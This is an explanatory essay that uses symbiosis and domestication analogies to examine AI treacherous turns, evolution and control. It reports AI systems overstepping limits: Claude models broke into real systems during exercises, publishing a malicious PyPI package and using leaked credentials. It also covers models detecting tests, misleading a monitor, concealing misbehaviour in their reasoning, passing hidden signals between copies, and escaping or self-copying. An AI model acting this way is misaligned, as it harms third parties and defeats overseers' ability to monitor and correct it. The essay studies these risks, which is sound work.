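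The important difference between the two kinds of partner is therefore that an evolved switch responds to signals that mattered in its ancestors' past, while a planner can respond to a situation that neither it nor its predecessors have encountered. This may make a planner harder to test. A biologist who knows the signal for an evolved switch can apply it to a sample and watch what happens. A planner acts when it estimates that an attempt would succeed, and people may be unable to produce that estimate safely, because an opportunity may have to be real to convince the planner.

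AI systems may or may not be able to plan ahead. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned rewards in past situations, so it can produce both fixed habits that resemble evolved switches and a general ability to plan.

### How far current systems can plan

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task these systems can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert needs, and most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that the system works alone for eight hours.

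By May 2026 the leading systems had nearly outgrown METR's test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November METR published an update with longer tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,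 which would turn a working week into about two working days or more than eleven.

Models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

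Figures from real work are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, and fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal data at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. The trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes in work inside OpenAI.

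Overpowering people or escaping their control would be more like the messy work than the benchmark. People would react to what the system did, it would have no automatic check on its progress, and it might not get a second try. Low reliability on such work keeps *p* low for now, but given the trend, it may not stay low for long.

A system needs much less skill to wait for an opportunity than to succeed once it acts, because while it waits it only has to do the work people give it. It does not even have to remember a plan from one task to the next, since it will reach the same decision each time if it weighs the same values against the same odds. Time horizons can therefore help us estimate when a planner might succeed, but they are very little evidence of whether a system is waiting.

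AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports more direct evidence. OpenAI found that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them and may then behave differently than they would in daily use. A system that plans ahead would do this, but so would one that had only learned to behave well in situations that look like tests.

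### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

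The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register there and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published the package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Most of these steps make sense only as preparation for later ones, so the case is good evidence that a current model can plan around unfamiliar obstacles.

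Anthropic found no sign that the planning served any goal beyond the exercise. The models did not try to hide what they had done or to escape oversight. Anthropic describes their faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they explained away evidence against what they planned to do. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

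In a treacherous turn, a planner waiting for its chance would behave well when it believed it was being tested and badly when the opportunity was real. Mythos 5 did nearly the reverse. It stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a later simulation, it took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of runs. In all of the harmful runs, it had expressed the belief that something about the situation was fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions in about a third of their runs, again only while stating that the environment was simulated.

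The evidence has weaknesses. Moderately clear signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, which is odd if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. In July the company largely accepted the models' own account of their beliefs, but in September it wrote that it should not have. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

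The planner's formula offers one explanation of the recklessness. The exercise had no intended solution within its limits. If only solving the task counts, staying within the limits (*C*) and trying and failing (*F*) are both worth zero. The threshold is then zero, so any chance of success justifies the attempt. On this account, the remedy is to make stopping worth something. Anthropic has since trained models on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding them only for accepting failure. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training of this and related kinds. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model had a median score of 4 and the other version 2. The comparison measured reasoning rather than break-ins, but the difference is in the direction this account predicts. Anthropic had left early versions of this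 training out of the released model and now considers that a mistake.

Training may also have played a part. Much of it takes place in simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have biased the models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, Mythos 5 could plan flexibly to reach its goal, but it was willing to take the route it found partly because of a trained response to conditions that no longer held. In a similar way, a sparse culture of *Vibrio fischeri* glows when someone adds the signal.

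### Whether a model can deceive

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that a language model in use has nothing to gain from deception, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. In biology, deception means passing on false information in a way that benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction, and it does not require conscious intention. A moth with misleading markings on its wings does not understand them, but the genes for the markings become more common when they fool predators. Talk of treachery assumes that an AI system has a similar stake. Without one, in Boudry's view, what looks like deception by a language model is only an appearance, like a chatbot's declaration of love.

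Boudry makes a similar point about goals. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and a deep impulse to preserve themselves. AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context, and a model without a task will sit idle indefinitely.

One reply is that we can predict a system's behaviour without settling whether it has interests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave this reply to another critic, Séb Krier of Google, defending talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". We can likewise read the values in the planner's formula as a summary of what a system chooses at different odds. Boudry partly agrees, granting that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

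For example, Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reads other models' work and flags dangerous actions, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and this misled the monitor, although Anthropic found no attempt to mislead anyone. For a person relying on that monitor, the result would have been the same as if Mythos 5 had lied.

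Boudry's claim about interests is also weaker for training than for use. If an answer gets a high grade by misleading the grader, training makes similar answers more likely. Success at misleading then affects which behaviour persists, much as it affects which genes for the moth's markings persist. Boudry could answer that training preserves a pattern of behaviour rather than a coherent agent, but the genes for a wing marking are not a coherent agent either. He and others also dispute whether developers' control over training makes AI systems more like domestic animals than wild ones.

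His point about goals is harder to answer. The treacherous turn requires a system whose goals stay much the same across many situations, including ones in which it has far more power. A model whose goals last only as long as its task has no reason to bide its time. The Anthropic incidents fit this description better than Bostrom's, because the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise, and some of them tried to stop it. But narrow goals were enough to cause real break-ins, and goals may broaden as people give systems longer tasks.

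If Boudry is right that models do not care about their own survival, threatening to withdraw a misbehaving model would not deter it. People would have to rely instead on changing which behavior training rewards, or on making harmful actions impossible.

### Early failures as warnings

A cheating strain gives warning because it is rare before it becomes common. A single planner gives no such warning, but a series of AI systems might. The threshold depends on the system's own estimate of *p*, and some systems will overestimate their chances. In the example above, a system that estimates its chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.1 will make the attempt, and nine in ten such attempts will fail. Other systems may act early because they expect their developer to replace them soon. If weaker or clumsier systems try first, people may learn of the danger while they can still contain it. These failures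 could also keep people testing, just as a steady supply of poor symbionts keeps hosts choosy in Foster and Kokko's model.

Anthropic calls its own incidents, and others from the summer of 2026, "valuable warning shots". In response, the company added new tests, monitors that can halt a run, and more of the training that rewards stopping. But the incidents were warnings about recklessness, and fixing that does not show that a developer's systems would cooperate if they had a good chance of winning. A more careful system would also make fewer of the clumsy attempts that provide this kind of warning.

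People can also draw the wrong lesson from accidents. In Bostrom's story, early accidents with driverless trucks and military drones lead many to call for smarter systems, and when those systems have fewer accidents, people trust them more. He suggests that an AI might also malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system they build more.

Warnings also have to arrive in time. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so systems could spend only a short time capable enough to try but too weak to succeed. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in the first search of its records and found it only in August, about two doublings later.

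## Who made the partner, and who decides what gets copied?

A rhizobium comes from a line of bacteria that multiplied in the soil long before any of them lived in a root. The plant had no part in making those bacteria successful, and it can only respond to what they do now. An AI system has no such independent past. People choose the data it learns from and the behaviour that training rewards, and they decide how many copies to run, if any.

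### What the maker can do

Peas admit good and bad strains alike and respond to the difference later, whereas a developer can test a model in thousands of invented situations before releasing it. Developers can also run exact copies of a model with one detail of the situation changed. Anthropic did something similar when it showed single outputs from Mythos 5's own break-in to copies of the model. If the results are bad, developers can retrain the model or return to an earlier version. They can also read some of what goes on inside it, although in the Mythos 5 case the readings gave only weak hints about whether the model believed what it wrote.

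These tools do not show which goal training has produced. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. If only finishing the course had scored points, nobody could have told Hendrycks's target-hitting boat program apart from one whose goal was to win the race. Retraining has the same weakness, because it corrects behaviour mainly in the kinds of cases the developer thought to include.

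Testing can also miss rare failures. A model that fails seriously once in every 1,000 uses has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05. At a million uses a day, that failure rate would mean 1,000 serious failures daily. This calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

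A developer can restore an earlier version of a model, but that does not undo what the later version did. It would not have removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the 15 systems that installed it. And if the developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep using their copies whatever the developer decides.

### Domesticated is not the same as safe

Who controls copying affects what we should expect selection to produce. Boudry and Friederich make this case in *The Selfish Machine?* against Hendrycks, who argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems. They accept that AI meets the three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. It has produced many meek and obedient animals because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding.

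In their view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but he then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. In blind selection, no one chooses the winners, and individuals that protect themselves and seize resources usually leave more descendants.

Domestication means human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates, and animals that escape this control completely are feral. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI clearly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

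They also warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most effectively. We can know that people's preferences determine what gets copied without knowing what those preferences are.

Hendrycks worries mainly that competition will override the preferences of any one developer. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers, regulators and courts all punished airlines for accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can go wrong in many more ways than an aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders also worked for millennia without knowing about genes, and sometimes produced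 poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with airlines holds only where failures are visible. A crash is public, and investigators can often find the cause. A model that misleads its users may still satisfy them, and then the market rewards it.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*, but came to a more worrying conclusion. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, is a small and safely enclosed ecosystem. Its programs compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites.

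Their chief objection to the domestication argument is that farmers and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. Farmers chose animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect the farmer's ability to control the herd. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people can control other species because people are more intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

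Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and the computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a drive to dominate does not come with intelligence and would have to be programmed in or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

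The chess example supports Boudry's point about motive but does not address the objection about means. Skill at finding software flaws or persuading people gives a program power over the person running it, which skill at chess does not. Mythos 5 got out of its exercise using the skills the exercise was meant to test, although it seemed to want only to complete the task. A more intelligent system may be no more inclined to escape, but it will be harder to contain if some other goal leads it to try.

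Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform may later select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for whatever gets past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also shaped medieval crops and dogs, and that their differing tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from human aims. That seems right about the source of the harm, but a careful developer still cannot stop others from selecting for harmful traits.

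The April paper's sharpest warning is about incomplete control over AI copying. If people delete most of the AI systems that copy themselves without permission, the survivors will be those best at avoiding deletion, just as an antibiotic that kills nearly all the bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The researchers therefore want central human control over copying, with no gaps.

Boudry accepts this reasoning for AI systems that have gone feral, and he thinks some probably will, through accident or malice. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Well-behaved AI would do much of the defending, so his forecast depends on that AI being at least as capable as the feral systems and as well behaved as it appears.

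### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for *PNAS*, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. The journal published it with their answer, *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They maintain that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that the more useful a system becomes, the harder it tends to be to control.

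In a later essay, Boudry grants that people will probably judge AI from the outside, but says the same was true of nearly all breeding until genetic engineering. Dog breeders succeeded without knowing how genes build a dog. However, an AI system might work out what people are selecting for and change its behaviour to match, which no dog could do.

Boudry and Friederich had considered this possibility in their earlier paper. They argued that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain how selection produces selfishness. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it leaves open whether training could produce an unwanted aim by accident, without selecting for selfishness. They say their argument does not rule out catastrophes of that kind.

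The two sides also disagree about the present danger. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Selection would also require the copies to vary, which is why Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. An AI system that can rewrite its own code could produce that variation.

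In the April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long been under selection in wild animals, whereas AI has been domesticated throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answered that precaution can also lead to deaths, as when Denmark and other countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often.

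The two sides largely agree in practice. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, and both sides think blind selection among such agents would be dangerous. They differ mainly over how soon that selection could begin and how much damage it could do.

### When AI systems design their successors

AI engineers make deliberate changes, so the word "breeder", which suggests that people only choose among chance variations, has never quite described their work. They also borrow ideas from rivals, so a useful feature can pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. As AI systems take over more of the design work, the changes will also reflect what those systems tend to build.

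Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replaces mutation with a branching tree of designs. Mutations in DNA are small and random, and a later mutation can roughly reverse an earlier one. In the tree, each program designs its successors, which may have little in common with it, and the process never returns to an earlier point. The amount of each program *n* in the next generation is

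*y<sub>n</sub>*(*t* + 1) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *Q<sub>nm</sub>* · *f<sub>m</sub>* · *y<sub>m</sub>*(*t*)

Here *y<sub>m</sub>* is the current amount of program *m*, *f<sub>m</sub>* is how much computing power people give its descendants, and *Q<sub>nm</sub>* is the chance that a successor designed by *m* is program *n*. People control *f*, so they can refuse to run a design, but they do not control *Q*, which depends on the designs the system proposes.

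The full Price equation shows why this matters. Besides the effect of selection, it includes a second term for the average difference between offspring and parents:

change in average trait = covariance of trait with relative success + average change from parent to offspring

The second average gives more weight to parents that leave more offspring. Suppose half of a group of AI systems are honest, and people allow each honest system 1.2 successors on average and each dishonest one 0.8. Selection alone would raise the honest share from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. But if a fifth of the successors that honest systems design are dishonest, and dishonest systems design only dishonest ones, the share falls to 48 per cent. Over many generations it settles at 40 per cent, even though people favour honest systems in every generation.

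Harris finds that reproductive success need not rise in such a tree, since each design may lead only to worse ones. It does rise to the highest level any reachable design can attain if that level is finite and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. In the example above, locked copies of honest systems would multiply by 1.2 per generation and eventually take over. Keeping a good version in service while testing its successors has a similar effect.

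Locking helps people only if the systems that get the most computing power are also the ones that serve people best. Harris considers a case in which a system's success is the sum of its real capability and its deception of human evaluators. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3. A system with 8 units of capability and 3 of deception scores 11, which beats the 10 scored by a fully capable and honest system. The highest possible score, 13, requires the maximum of both. With locking and a finite maximum, the population therefore ends up as capable and as deceptive as the available designs allow.

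This result assumes that deception helps a system succeed, that the two traits pass independently to successors, and that being deceptive does not make a system less capable. It does not require any system to start with a selfish aim, which Boudry and Friederich had thought such arguments must assume. Boudry argues that deception currently reduces an AI system's chances of success, because developers retrain the system in response. That is plausible for deception that they catch. If they catch enough of it, deception reduces success on balance and Harris's conclusion no longer follows, although deception that goes unnoticed still helps a system succeed.

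Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, as OpenAI's agents did when they tampered with the system that graded them. The model is also limited because its AI systems do not communicate or react to what people do, and they cannot merge their code, although borrowing code is common in real software.

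### Fast search towards the wrong target

Directed change can also be faster than selection acting on chance variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a changed environment. In the Darwinian version, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the population changes only as better-suited lineages spread. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed version, they produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them, keep the best one for further learning, and decide how many variants to try. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed adaptation is the fastest and Darwinian adaptation the slowest. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out very rare.

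To measure the cost of unsuitable behaviour, Lo and Zhao use a simple choice between two actions. In each generation only one of the actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no descendants. If action A succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose A. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the lineage loses growth in each generation equal to

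*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and the lineage starts at *f* = 0.6, which reduces its growth by about 2 per cent per generation. Suppose also that the system's evaluator wrongly scores 0.5 highest. As the system searches, its behaviour moves from 0.6 to 0.5, and trying more variants only speeds up this move. Its measured score rises while the real loss grows to about 8 per cent.

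Lo and Zhao find that selection on real outcomes can eventually correct such an error, though perhaps slowly. But in their model, a correction is a change that helps the AI population grow, so it would help people only if the systems that spread best also serve people.

AI systems can already work fast when the target is exact. Lo and Zhao describe about 10,000 OpenAI agents that took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents spent another 17 hours formalising and checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI system serves human interests.

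### How strong a penalty should be

People can try to correct a system's direction by penalising bad conduct, but harsher penalties do not always improve its behaviour. In their separate paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system. A self-directed system puts all its resources into spreading. A compliant system puts 10 per cent into helping people. A feigning system is self-directed but puts 15 per cent into appearing compliant. An escaping system puts 20 per cent into copying itself through channels that people do not control.

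People reduce the copying of any system they judge self-directed by a fraction π, and they misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10 per cent of the time. Feigning and escaping systems avoid the penalty altogether. Compared with a system that has no costs or penalties, the types grow at these rates:

- self-directed: 1 − 0.9π
- compliant: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) = 0.9 − 0.09π
- feigning: 0.85
- escaping: 0.80

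Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones when 0.9 − 0.09π is greater than 1 − 0.9π, so π must be above 0.1/0.81, or about 0.12. Without errors of judgement, any penalty above 0.10 would outweigh what compliant systems lose by helping. The threshold is higher because some self-directed systems avoid the penalty and some compliant ones receive it.

The penalty π has an upper limit because people punish some compliant systems by mistake. Those systems lose more as the penalty rises, while the feigning systems lose nothing. Compliance beats feigning only while 0.9 − 0.09π exceeds 0.85, so π must be below 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56.

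| Penalty (π) | Self-directed | Compliant | Feigning | Escaping | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.896 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 0.2 | 0.820 | 0.882 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.855 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.837 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Feigning |

Under the same formulas, the safe range would be wider if people misjudged systems only 5 per cent of the time. Compliance would then be the best strategy at every penalty above about 0.11, because the loss from wrongful penalties would no longer exceed the loss from feigning. If the loss from feigning were less than about 11 per cent, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy. Judging systems more accurately and increasing the loss from feigning therefore do more good than making penalties more severe. Legumes have an advantage here because the nitrogen a nodule delivers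 is what the plant needs.

Lo and Zhao chose these costs and error rates for illustration, and real feigning systems would sometimes get caught. But they cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal it instead of stopping.

### Judging a particular system

Whether an AI system is domesticated depends first on who can start another copy of it. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, that is the developer. For a model with public weights, it is anyone with suitable hardware. If an agent can obtain computing power and install itself on it, it may be the agent. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into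 measurable thresholds. Possible measures include the share of copies that start without human approval and the time it would take to shut down every copy.

Control over copying helps much less if people select for appearances. Selecting by user ratings rewards answers that seem helpful, including flattering ones. Selecting by whether the advice later worked comes closer to rewarding real help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code, falls somewhere between the two. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people wrote the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors. On his evidence, people are still the breeders, but they are breeding for success on those tests.

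People may also lose the control they have now. Thieves might steal a model's weights, or a company might let AI systems decide which successors to run while its managers approve every choice without understanding it. If systems that feign good behaviour had spread under the old controls, they would stop behaving well when those controls ended. Lo and Zhao compare this to a treacherous turn by a whole population, except that it requires no deliberate deception.

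Truly compliant systems could also become less common relative to self-directed ones. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent, and people no longer favour the systems that help. After 50 AI generations, or one human generation in this example, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.077). The decline can also be hard to notice at first. In three simulations where people still gave helpful systems some advantage, helpful actions averaged at least 87 per cent of the total over the first human generation after controls ended, but their share was falling towards long-run levels of between 20 and 48 per cent.

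A reader commenting on Boudry's essay makes the more hopeful point that feral dogs still behave more like dogs than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AI systems might likewise keep much of their training. Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems outside human control would probably plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend heavily on the goals they had when they escaped, which developers have no reliable way to check.

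## One agent or a population?

Cheating among rhizobia and the plant's sanctions against it both depend on differences within the rhizobial population. A company, by contrast, may run many thousands of copies of one AI model, all with the same weights. If those copies begin to harm people, they may all do so at once, and people may have no better variant to favour.

### Relatedness inside a host

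A host may carry one strain of symbiont or many. Biologists describe this using relatedness, which is 1 when all the symbionts in a host are clones and close to 0 when they are no more alike than random members of their species.

Suppose a bacterium gives up one descendant to help its host, and the healthier host provides enough food for three more, spread evenly over all its bacteria. If the helper's strain makes up a tenth of those bacteria, it gets back 0.3 descendants for the one it gave up, and if it makes up half, it gets back 1.5. Helping leaves the strain with more descendants overall once it makes up more than a third of the bacteria in the host.

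Unrelated symbionts also compete in ways that can hurt the host. *As you weed, so shall you reap* explains that a symbiont can succeed by outcompeting the others in its host or by belonging to a group that does well together. The less related the symbionts are, the more their success depends on outcompeting one another, often by using up the host's resources quickly. The paper describes an exception in the algae that damselfish farm. The fish constantly weed their patches, so the fastest-growing algae win, and these are the ones the fish prefer.

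Patel and West (2022), in *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis*, report from earlier comparisons across many partnerships that symbionts generally seem to help more when they are closely related to one another. Even so, hosts may not evolve to keep their symbionts uniform. Frank (1996), in *Host-symbiont conflict over the mixing of symbiotic lineages*, found that less mixing would often make symbionts less harmful and hosts better off on average, but a gene that makes a host prevent mixing spreads only if that host's own symbionts become less harmful. Otherwise, preventing mixing burdens the host now, while greater helpfulness evolves only later.

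Patel and West suggest that hosts may also gain at once. Some bacteria make more toxins when they detect rival strains, so a host with fewer strains loses less to their fighting. In the simplest version of their model, a host that puts a fraction *g* of its resources into reducing mixing has fitness

(1 − *g*) × (*r* + *g*(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the relatedness it starts with. If *r* is 0.2, the best choice is *g* = 0.375, which raises relatedness to 0.5. If *r* is already 0.5 or more, the best choice is to spend nothing.

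Some hosts control which symbionts reproduce. *Host control of symbiont transmission* (Frank, 1996) describes hosts that separate the symbionts they pass to their offspring from those that only work in the host's body. This reduces competition among the symbionts and the harm that competition causes. Most deployed copies of an AI model resemble the working symbionts, because nothing a copy does in a conversation passes to later versions unless the developer trains on it.

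Copies of a model are as closely related as clones, but this does not make them help people the way clones may help a plant. Clones in one plant all live on the plant they help, whereas copies of a model work for millions of people, and harming one person may take nothing from the copies that work for others. When all the partners are alike, the host also cannot choose a better one, much as mediocre rhizobia largely escape punishment when they fill most of a plant's nodules. Natural selection gave bacteria their tendency to help relatives, but copies of a model will help one another only if something in their training or instructions leads them to.

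### What identical copies do together

Suppose each of 1,000 copies of an AI system makes a serious error on 1 per cent of days. If the errors are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and people can compare them with the other 990. If the copies always fail together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average number of errors is the same, but when the copies fail together, no working copy is left to take over. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes correlated failures among the risks of relying on many similar systems.

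Identical copies may also give less warning of a treacherous turn. Copies of one model in similar circumstances are likely to make similar estimates of their chance of success, so there may be no overconfident copies that try early and fail. However, when one copy behaves badly in a test, people learn something about all the others, which they seldom can from a single bacterium in a mixed population.

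Copies can sometimes coordinate without a shared plan. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), researchers gave a model two words, told it which was the target, and had it write a description of each. A separate copy then had to identify the target from the descriptions. Models did better with copies of themselves than with other models, probably because training had given the copies the same habits. Most did much worse when the first copy had to avoid any signal an observer could detect, but one leading model remained almost perfect. The result shows that copies can pass a hidden signal, but because the task was only a choice between two words, it gives little evidence about whether they would use one against people.

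Whether copies of a model behave like parts of one agent may also depend partly on developers' choices, including how they describe the model to itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models could approve making another copy that would not help with their task. Unmodified models approved a copy of themselves 15 per cent of the time and never approved a copy of an unrelated system. Researchers then described the model to itself as something that could exist in many places, such as a set of weights or a lineage. The models became more willing to copy any system, and the gap in favour of their own copies grew from 15 percentage points to between 20 and 27. They also treated any one copy as dispensable as long as another remained. A description that identified the model with one running copy did not strengthen the preference for its own copies.

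### A model of shared failures

Lo and Zhao built their model of coexistence around the fact that related AI systems can fail together. A fault in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown may stop every copy in a lineage, and people then decide which copies to restore. In each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into producing more copies. The model has four main quantities:

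- *p* is the chance that a shared failure strikes in a given generation.
- *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- *s* is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore a copy that helped with probability *s* and one that did not with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* = 0.5 means that they do not distinguish between them.
- *h* is self-restoration, the amount the lineage can restore without people, as a fraction of what people can restore.

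If people offer restoration and nothing else, the fraction of copies that help in the fastest-growing lineage is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against failure. The second allows for unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake, and the third for protection the lineage can provide for itself.

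With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, 20 per cent of copies help if targeting is perfect and there is no self-restoration. If targeting is 90 per cent accurate, the second term is about 0.12 and the share falls to about 8 per cent. If the lineage can also supply a tenth of the restoration that people can, the third term subtracts another 0.12 and no copies help.

A mixture of copies that help and copies that don't does best because growth compounds over many generations. With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, a lineage in which no copy helps dies out at the first failure. If every copy helps, helping reduces the lineage's growth per generation by about 10 per cent. If a fifth of the copies help, helping and failures together reduce it by about 5 per cent.

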